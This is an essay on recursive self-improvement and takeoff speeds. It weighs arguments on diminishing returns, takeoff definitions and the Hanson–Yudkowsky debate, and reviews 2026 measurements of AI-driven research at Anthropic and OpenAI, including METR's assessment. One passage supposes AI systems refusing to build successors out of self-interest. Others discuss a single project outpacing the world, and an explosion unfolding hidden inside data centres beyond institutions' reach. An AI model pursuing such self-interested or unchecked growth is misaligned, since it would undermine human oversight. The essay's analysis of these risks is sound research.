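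The results differ because the baseline counts the raw amount of computing power, while the alternative counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Those experiments grew as the models grew. Invented numbers show how this can reverse the result. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to a researcher's wage, and a company responds by buying 400 times as much per researcher. This looks like a strong shift towards the cheaper input, with an elasticity of 2.6. But suppose a frontier-sized experiment now takes a thousand times as much computing power as before. Each experiment is then a hundred times more expensive relative to a wage, and the company runs only 0.4 times as many per researcher. This is a small cut relative to the price rise, so the elasticity is 0.2.

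The baseline count is closer to the truth if experiments on small models reliably predict what works on large ones, and the alternative is closer if many ideas fail only at full size. Data from four companies over eleven years can't show which is right, especially since humans did nearly all the research in that period.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

Even if nothing outside the loop slows it down, the improvements themselves might get smaller. Walsh noted that AI systems have often made easy gains at first and then become very hard to improve. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who replied to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), expects improvements to become rarer and smaller after the easy ones.

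Chalmers answered this worry by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differed by what Chalmers called a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. If small differences in ability have such large effects, a 10 per cent gain might well lead to a further gain of more than 10 per cent.

Thorstad has two good objections to this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that the same returns will last through many rounds. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. It is also not clear that the gap in design ability was small, since the computer itself is evidence that it was large.

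Thorstad points to the fishing-out effect in other kinds of research. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same decline as human researchers, because the remaining problems are harder, whoever works on them.

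His most relevant example is the computer chip. Economists have found that keeping up Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds, because chips improved so much over the same period. At one doubling every two years, there were between 21 and 22 doublings, so each one made further progress only about 14 per cent harder. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, each doubling would also have doubled the research labour, which is far more than was needed to offset the added difficulty.

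Falling productivity therefore does not rule out an explosion. Thorstad grants that many models of an explosion include declining productivity, but he thinks that even a small decline would compound over many rounds. The chip figures show that growth in labour also compounds, and can do so faster than the decline in productivity.

Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom has the same problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calculated how fast a system improves by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom assumed here that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he cited Moore's law, which he supposed roughly constant effort had kept going. Thorstad is right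 that effort was not constant. But the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the effort needed for each added transistor still fell by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Bostrom's inference fails only if the extra transistors did not bring a similar amount of extra intelligence.

Thorstad argues that computers' intelligence has not grown as fast as their hardware has improved, and this is the best part of his case. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in that time. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, exponential growth in intelligence would require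 even faster growth in computing power.

These measures have the problem of scale described earlier. The loop depends on how much more research a system could do, and neither Elo points nor the odds of winning a game measure that. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open. They expect slow progress if each new capability takes exponentially more effective computing power, and exponential growth if capability rises in proportion to effective computing power. They add that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 found performance speeding up on many benchmarks in recent years, which fits poorly with steady linear gains.

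### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Some researchers have tried to measure the returns directly, by estimating how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. This number is the ratio λ/β from the research equation, and it must be above 1 for an explosion to happen on a fixed amount of computing power.

The simplest method compares growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year by the estimate given earlier, and about sixfold by a newer estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite. Research effort is harder to measure, so the table shows the returns these figures would imply if effort had doubled or quadrupled each year.

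| Yearly growth in research effort | Efficiency grows 3-fold | Efficiency grows 6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The fourfold row is plausible if research effort includes the computing power used for experiments. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. An estimate that credits researchers alone for progress that the extra chips made possible will overstate the returns to their work.

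In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, published estimates for several kinds of software. Their estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good development records, was about 0.8, just below the threshold of 1. Most of the other areas had central estimates above 1, but with wide ranges. Chess software is easy to measure, but it may be a poor guide to language models because developers have been improving it for decades and may have used up more of the easy ideas.

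Eth and Davidson concluded from such evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2 the loop accelerates, but at 0.4 each doubling takes much longer than the last.

Both papers draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, so the three sources are not independent. Together they justify taking an explosion seriously, but the evidence is too weak to say one is more likely than not.

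Returns from human research are also hard to apply to machines. *Rebooting the singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson's reply to recent philosophical critics, uses a model that treats doubling effective computing power as doubling the number of AI researchers. When Kirk-Giannini posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that copies of one AI system don't bring different ideas and training, as different people do. Asking five copies of ChatGPT for research ideas doesn't make the best idea five times as good.

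Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of an imaginary researcher called Ava. A company that keeps hiring engineers soon runs out of good candidates, but a company that could copy Ava would get someone just as talented every time. The copies could learn different things and work on different problems. The commenter agreed that a few copies would help a lot, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots. If so, λ would be lower for a large workforce of copies than for people, and estimates based on human research would make an explosion seem more likely than it is.

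### Limits to self-improvement

Chalmers accepted that every real growth process meets a limit, and noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource. His argument requires only that the limit be far enough above the human level for something dramatic to happen before growth reaches it.

Thorstad thinks physical limits could apply early. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and shrinking them further causes quantum effects that are hard to control. Packing in more transistors takes more energy and produces heat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Engineers may find ways around each of these problems, but he expects growth to slow while they look.

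These limits apply to one way of making chips, and intelligence may still be able to increase a great deal. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach, or come close to, the highest intelligence possible. The constraints on the human brain support his view. It runs on roughly twenty watts, had to fit through a birth canal, and uses cells that signal far more slowly than transistors.

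Gradual improvement could also stop if every small change to a design makes it worse, even though a very different design would be better. Chalmers answered that a mind can be varied in so many ways that it is unlikely all small changes would make it worse. He added that designers who see a promising design far from the current one can build it directly, which evolution cannot do.

Software improvements are also limited, because every task requires some minimum amount of computation. Thorstad suspects that some algorithms and architectures are already close to their best achievable performance. Data might also run short, although Genewein and colleagues think AI systems could overcome this fairly smoothly by learning from data they generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. Genewein and colleagues also say nobody knows when such obstacles would start to matter for automated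 AI research.

Chalmers considered the most likely obstacle to be a decision by people or machines not to build more intelligent systems. People might refuse to build AI+, or governments might prevent it. The machines might also decline to build their successors, either because people designed them that way or because they realised that a more intelligent successor would not be in their interest. Chalmers thought a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better ones might be enough for an explosion if it came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might already be in a position to stop it.

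### What follows if every premise is true

If there is a self-amplifying ability, if research does not have to wait for chips and experiments, and if returns hold up for long enough, AI systems will rise rapidly above the human level until a limit stops them. The argument does not require infinite intelligence. Chalmers considered an infinite rise only as a thought experiment, in which every machine is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last without end, and he expected the laws of physics to prevent it. The rise could still be very large because, as Ord notes, capability may increase enormously in the short time before a growth model fails.

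Much of Thorstad's case concerns the size of this range. He argues against growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but concedes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use that difference in their reply, separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly says that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly cause dangerous changes in a short time. Even a large rise in intelligence would not make machines all-powerful, and Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that a superintelligence could certainly cure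 ageing or upload human brains.

The argument also gives no date. Chalmers's "soon after" needs an additional premise, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. With a steady 10 per cent gain per generation, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. That is almost a century if each generation takes two years, about twelve years if it takes three months, and less than a year if it takes one week.

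## Gradual and sudden versions

A takeoff that lasts a century would leave people in a very different position from one that lasts less than a year, even if both ended at the same level of intelligence. Writers usually call the long kind slow or soft and the short kind fast or hard. Those terms also blur the separate question of whether capability rises continuously or jumps.

A jump means a single step worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI companies release one model at a time, so any graph of AI progress has steps in it, and a step counts as a jump only if it is far larger than the trend would lead people to expect. Length and continuity can combine in four ways:

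| | Continuous | With a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Short takeoff | AI systems speed up research month by month and reach superintelligence eighteen months after human level | A laboratory tries a new algorithm on a human-level system, which becomes superintelligent within a week |
| Long takeoff | Capability rises a little every year for forty years | Progress crawls for thirty years after human level, one discovery brings a leap, and ten more years of slow work follow |

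Progress can therefore be smooth and still be fast. Alexander's post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is about as high as the points a millimetre away. The post discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

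### Measuring a takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Governments would have time to try out policies and set up new institutions during a slow takeoff, but the outcome of a fast one would depend on preparations people had already made.

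In Bostrom's formula, the speed of a takeoff equals design effort (his "optimization power") divided by recalcitrance, and both can change during the takeoff. At first human developers supply nearly all the effort, but the system contributes more as it improves. Bostrom called the point at which it contributes most of the effort the "crossover". Recalcitrance can also drop suddenly. If a human-level program lacks only a small piece of software, and the world already has enough computers to run a million copies, then a modest discovery adds a million researchers almost at once.

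The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". By this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because weaker AI that can double the economy in four years should come before AI that can double it in one. A slow takeoff in this sense brings large changes sooner, since weaker systems are transforming the economy before superintelligence arrives.

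Economic history gives the test some support. Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how many years world output took to double, starting from the year 0: 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. No doubling took less than a third as long as the one before, so a leap straight to a one-year doubling would break the pattern. But the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer, so recent growth shows no sign of approaching a four-year doubling.

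The two definitions can disagree about the same events. Suppose world output starts at 100 and its growth rate doubles every year:

| Year | World output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 104 | 4% |
| 2 | 112 | 8% |
| 3 | 130 | 16% |
| 4 | 172 | 32% |
| 5 | 282 | 64% |
| 6 | 643 | 128% |

In the yearly figures, output first doubles within a single year between years 5 and 6. It had already more than doubled between years 1 and 5, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Bostrom's test depends on when human-level AI and superintelligence arrive, which the table does not show. With the same output figures, the takeoff is moderate if human-level AI arrives in year 3 and superintelligence in year 5, but fast if they arrive a day apart in year 5.

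Failing Christiano's test does not prove that there was a jump. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* questions whether AI progress would show up in economic output well before AI became superintelligent. A reply to it describes an economy in which AI can replace people perfectly and AI output triples every year. If human output stays constant, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output. In the four years before that, the economy grows by almost 98 per cent, just short of the doubling the test requires.

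If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the economy's first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. The economy has grown by less than 13 per cent over the previous four years, so the takeoff is clearly fast by Christiano's test. AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases.

Economic output can also lag behind capability. If laws kept a superintelligent system out of every business, output would barely change, but the system could still be dangerous. Davidson avoided this problem by measuring what AI could readily do, whether or not anyone used it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do 100 per cent, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that this would take less than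 three months, 25 per cent that it would take less than a year, 50 per cent less than three years and 80 per cent less than ten.

When Davidson counted only the tasks in AI research and development, his estimate of the chance of a takeoff in less than three years fell from about 50 per cent to 30. He expected AI to automate its own research before the rest of the economy, so research automation would already be well under way when the takeoff measured across the whole economy began.

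### One project or many

How long a takeoff lasts also affects who controls the result. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The exchange became known as the "Foom" debate, after Yudkowsky's word for an AI suddenly becoming much more capable.

Hanson's sequence of growth modes also allows for fast growth, with an economy that doubles every month or so. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether the growth would be local, meaning that one project could start with a small share of the world's resources and outgrow everyone else combined.

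Yudkowsky thought a lead of a few months could be enough to make an AI project unbeatable. In his view, intelligence depends on a fairly small number of deep insights, and a team that found the last of them would have a system able to improve its own design. Each improvement would help the project make the next, without having to trade with anyone or wait for outsiders to invent something.

Hanson thought that intelligence depends mostly on a huge collection of tools, knowledge and specialised skills, which no single team could reproduce. Firms buy these from one another, copy rivals' ideas and hire away their staff. Farming and industry made the world economy grow much faster, but neither let one village or factory take it over. He expected AI to improve through many contributions from many firms, and the gains to spread among them.

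The main question is whether the important improvements are few and general or numerous and specialised. If a few ideas matter most, whoever combines them first can pull ahead, but nobody can have more than a small share of the ideas if thousands of small ones matter.

In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. This version of DeepMind's Go program started with only the rules, played against itself and was superhuman within days. A single simple method had replaced a large amount of human Go knowledge. Hanson answered that Go is a very narrow task compared with running a business or doing science, so AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about how many tools general intelligence needs.

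Language models have since supported part of each position. One general model can write code, translate and answer legal questions, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than a market in thousands of specialised AI tools would. But the models came from large companies that spent billions of dollars on other companies' chips, and competitors have repeatedly caught up. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter *Interconnects*, describes two or three laboratories becoming an oligopoly. That is far fewer firms than Hanson envisaged, but more than the single project Yudkowsky had in mind. The essay also holds that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff.

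### Software, chip technology and chip production

Whether one project could race ahead depends partly on what it needs from the outside world. In 2025 Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, divided the improvement process into three feedback loops:

| Loop | What AI would improve | What each round waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and training methods | Experiments and training runs, which take days to months |
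| Chip technology | Chip designs and the processes for making chips | Manufacturing, which takes months for a new design and often years for new equipment |
| Chip production | The number of chips, using AI and robots to build and run factories | New factories, machinery and power stations, which usually take years |

The software loop would probably start first and go fastest, because it can run on existing chips. The chip technology loop would be slower, because factories have to build a new design before it can help with research. The chip production loop would be the slowest, but it could continue after software and chip designs had stopped improving.

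Suppose a chip factory and everything it depends on take two years to build, and then produce enough to build another set every two years. Production would grow 32-fold in a decade. If each round of software improvement took three months, there would be time for forty rounds in the same decade. Robots might shorten construction a great deal, but concrete would still need time to set and machines would have to be shipped overseas.

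The loops can also reinforce one another. If each doubling of research effort brings only 0.7 doublings in software efficiency, software improvement slows down on its own, because 0.7 is below the threshold of 1. If the same growth in effort also brings 0.5 doublings in chip performance, the total is 1.2 doublings, and the combined process can accelerate. A later, more gradual explosion could therefore still happen even if a software explosion failed.

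The division also helps clarify the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A software explosion could happen inside one company's data centres, and outsiders might notice little until it was far along. An explosion that relied on chip production would need mines, factories, power stations and thousands of suppliers, so it would be much harder to hide. More of its gains would also go to countries with strong industries.

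### Altman's gentle singularity

The best-known description of a gradual singularity is *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), written by the head of a company trying to bring one about. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it was much less strange than people had expected. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes, though intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant". He thought people would quickly get used to each new ability and start asking for the next, as they had with chatbots.

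His essay included both the software and the production loops. Scientists were already reporting that AI made them two or three times as productive, and he called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also imagined that people would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that the robots would then run mines, trucks and factories and build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

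Altman thought this would feel manageable because exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. Every exponential curve looks this way, whether it doubles every ten years or every ten days, so its shape doesn't show whether people could keep up. In the same essay, he considered AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. That would make research 10 to 120 times as fast, which is gradual only in that it need not involve a jump.

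He was optimistic partly because people had found new kinds of work after the Industrial Revolution. He expected them to do so again, even though whole classes of jobs would disappear. He also said a good outcome depended on first solving the alignment problem, which he described as guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people really want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

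In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi welcomed Altman's openness but objected that the essay tried to reassure people when the default outcome was not fine at all. Altman's two conditions make this a fair complaint, because gradual progress leads to the same danger as a sudden jump if nobody has solved the alignment problem by the time superintelligence arrives. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman had begun to think about what would come after superintelligence.

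### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the transformation will be much slower. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the inference that more capable AI will rapidly change the world, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

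They divide the process into four stages: inventing methods, developing products, early adoption, and the wider adaptation of organisations and laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan illustrated the first two stages with language models and the AI code editors that companies build from them. Rapid progress in the first stage does not remove the delays in the others.

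Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, factories gained little productivity from electric motors. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines, retrained workers and managed them differently, none of which a better motor would have done for them.

Adoption can also look faster than it is. A study found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are two years old, but the number of people who have tried a tool can still overstate how many rely on it.

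High-stakes uses bring further delays because people cannot safely learn from large numbers of mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing a game harmed nobody. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated rounds of driving, collecting data and updating the software, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developers' tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which suggests the doctor already suspected an infection.

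Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI research might speed itself up, perhaps without limit. They think a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins, and that even extremely fast progress in methods would not remove the later delays. They see little sense in comparing AI with unaided humans, because people can use AI too. When a task needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast part and keep control of the whole system. They explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, saying it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own.

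The journalist Derek Thompson called the essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI. He cited the AI researcher François Chollet's observation that AI still could not do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. The observation is good evidence that doing many tasks is different from doing a job, though it cannot show how long AI will remain unable to do the last tasks.

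### Replies from the sudden side

Slow adoption by hospitals and factories need not slow AI research. AI companies build the systems, know how to use them and can give them to their own researchers as soon as they work. A software explosion could therefore run for months while most offices still used older chatbots. Alexander, who co-wrote the forecast AI 2027, treated recursive self-improvement as a crux in his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor and was surprised that they had said so little about it.

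Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot overcome the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems. They also thought the field was nowhere close to it. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. Their forecast therefore depends partly on a question that evidence from AI laboratories can help to answer.

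Steady gains in capability can also have sudden effects. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does its share of the work almost instantly. When AI can do 90 per cent of the work, people need 10 hours to finish. At 99 per cent they need one hour, and at 100 per cent they need none. The last 10 percentage points bring a far greater speed-up than the first 90, even if AI gains one point every month. This explains how Chollet's observation could hold for years and then stop being true for many jobs within a short time.

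Yudkowsky and others also point to human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and built on a similar plan, yet only humans have science and cities. If a modest change in brain design made that much difference, a modest change in an AI system might too. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival, not technological ability. AI companies work hard to make every generation of their systems useful, so he expects them to find the intermediate abilities that evolution passed over. This is a good reason to expect fewer jumps, but companies can only optimise for abilities they know how to measure and train.

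### Why a smooth curve can outrun institutions

Institutions react after a delay, and capability keeps rising in the meantime. Suppose a parliament needs three years to notice a problem, agree on a law and set up a regulator. If the relevant capability doubles every ten years, it will be 23 per cent higher when the regulator starts work. If it doubles every year, it will be eight times as high, and if it doubles every three months, about four thousand times as high. Growth is smooth in all three cases, so there may never be a sudden event that prompts the parliament to act faster.

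The delay can be harmful even if the best systems stop improving. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI task keeps falling fourfold a year, a task that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years and less than a thousand dollars in ten. A safety rule that works because only a few companies can afford a dangerous task would gradually stop working, with no new invention to alert people. They caution that costs may fall less than this, for example if much of the useful work needs larger models.

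They also suggest that progress beyond human-level AI could bring a series of transformations in different fields instead of a single change. Institutions would then face each new transformation before they had finished adapting to the last. Davidson's central estimate is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of all jobs to being able to do all of them.

The best reply from the normal-technology side is that slow institutions can slow the technology too. If a hospital cannot use a diagnostic system until a regulator approves it, the regulator's delay also delays the risk. This protection is much weaker when people can use a system without permission, or when the first failure does its damage before anyone can respond.

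In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading seems to have played a part, and regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the episode as an example of society regulating a new danger once it appears. The rules came after the crash, but they could still help because the market had survived and had not changed radically while regulators wrote them.

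## Whether the feedback loop has started

In the broad sense of recursive self-improvement, the loop is already running, because AI companies use their models to write and test the code that trains the next ones. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) asked whether a process counts if humans still do some of the steps while AI speeds up the rest, and remarked that this already seems to be happening. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined recursive self-improvement more narrowly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), as a system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. The company wrote that "we are not there yet". People now dispute how strong the loop is and whether it has sped up AI progress.

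### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

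Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models assigned the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The headline figure also depends on where the line falls between AL3 and AL4. If a quarter of all tasks moved from just below that line to just above it, the figure would rise by 25 percentage points, even though AI would be doing only slightly more.

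Anthropic's figures from June have similar problems. The company said Claude was writing over 80 per cent of its new code and that its code output had risen eightfold. As Tom's Hardware noted, Anthropic itself called lines of code a poor proxy for output and said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain. On an internal test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times that speed by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to get a fourfold speedup. The result is impressive, but the test has a fixed goal and a computer can score the answer, which isn't true of much research.

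Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. The models proposed a better next step than the human researcher had taken in 64 per cent of 129 cases. But the company had picked cases where the human's choice left room for improvement, so the result doesn't measure how often the models would do better on typical research decisions.

OpenAI made a comparable claim on 6 September, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that a human had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI set the definition and made the measurements itself, so outsiders can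 say little about how much the intern adds. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also mentions.

Conitzer tried a small version of the loop as an ordinary user. With a single prompt, he got an AI system to train as large a language model as it could. When he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that had built it, mainly because computing power was limited. Conitzer concluded that AI can now carry out many of the necessary steps, though this is different from having the ideas that would make a successor better.

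### Time horizons and capability scores

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also reads an 80 per cent horizon off the same curve. The 80 per cent horizon is always much shorter and is more useful to someone deciding whether to hand over work without checking it.

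The 50 per cent horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, but METR flags anything above 16 hours as less reliable. In January 2026 METR increased the number of test tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, still a small number. If a model succeeds at most of these, its 50 per cent horizon is longer than nearly all the tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. The newest models may have much longer horizons than the older ones, but METR's tests can no longer measure how much longer. The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear criteria for success, so a 17-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any two days of a researcher's job.

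The Brazilian magazine *Exame* reported that a September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers mentioned tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. The latest time horizons are uncertain, so any extrapolation from them is uncertain too.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. By Epoch's figures, the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and it has since risen by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. AI can hardly have been the main cause of the 2024 speed-up, since Anthropic says Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's code before February 2025. The pace can therefore nearly double without the feedback loop, so a speed-up of that size is not enough to show that the loop has started.

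The steady rise since then is evidence against a strong loop, because AI's share of the work grew enormously over the same period. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them.

### Why more automation need not mean faster progress

When AI takes over one stage of research, the remaining stages limit the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing large amounts of code.

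Thomas Kwa tried to estimate from Anthropic's code figures how much more productive its researchers had become. A discussion of his post shows how much the answer depends on bottlenecks. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work that AI cannot speed up. Then even if AI wrote the code instantly, they could at most double the amount they produce. Anthropic reported far more than a doubling, so either AI also sped up the other work, or much of the new code requires less of it. In the second case, researchers may be testing more ideas because testing takes less effort, while finding good ones about as often as before.

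People's own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In spring 2025 METR gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks from their own projects and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the developers took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current ones. The misjudgement is still relevant because companies continue to survey their staff about how much AI helps them.

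In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample and how the questions were asked. METR also argued, in the opposite direction, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

By October, Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model were estimating in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

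If AI makes half of a research cycle 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole cycle runs only about 1.8 times as fast. The staff could therefore be right about their own work even though the company's progress had not quite doubled. For the company to progress much faster, AI would also have to shorten the training runs, experiments and reviews in the other half.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

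The best evidence so far on the pace comes from METR's visit to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

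METR published its conclusions on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The estimates vary with the method and with the models they include:

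| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same measurement with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

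Every figure is above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

The unreleased models help to explain why METR found more acceleration than Epoch's public scores suggest. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. Including internal models gives a more current picture, but it can make the recent slope look too steep. Companies release models some time after building them, and a graph may date older models by their release and recent ones by the end of their training. METR's data did include one unreleased model from 2022, but one early example could not fully correct for this.

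METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The scores may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually low. For example, if a score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. If 10 points was unusually low and the normal rate was 13, progress is less than 1.5 times the normal rate.

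### Whether AI caused the acceleration

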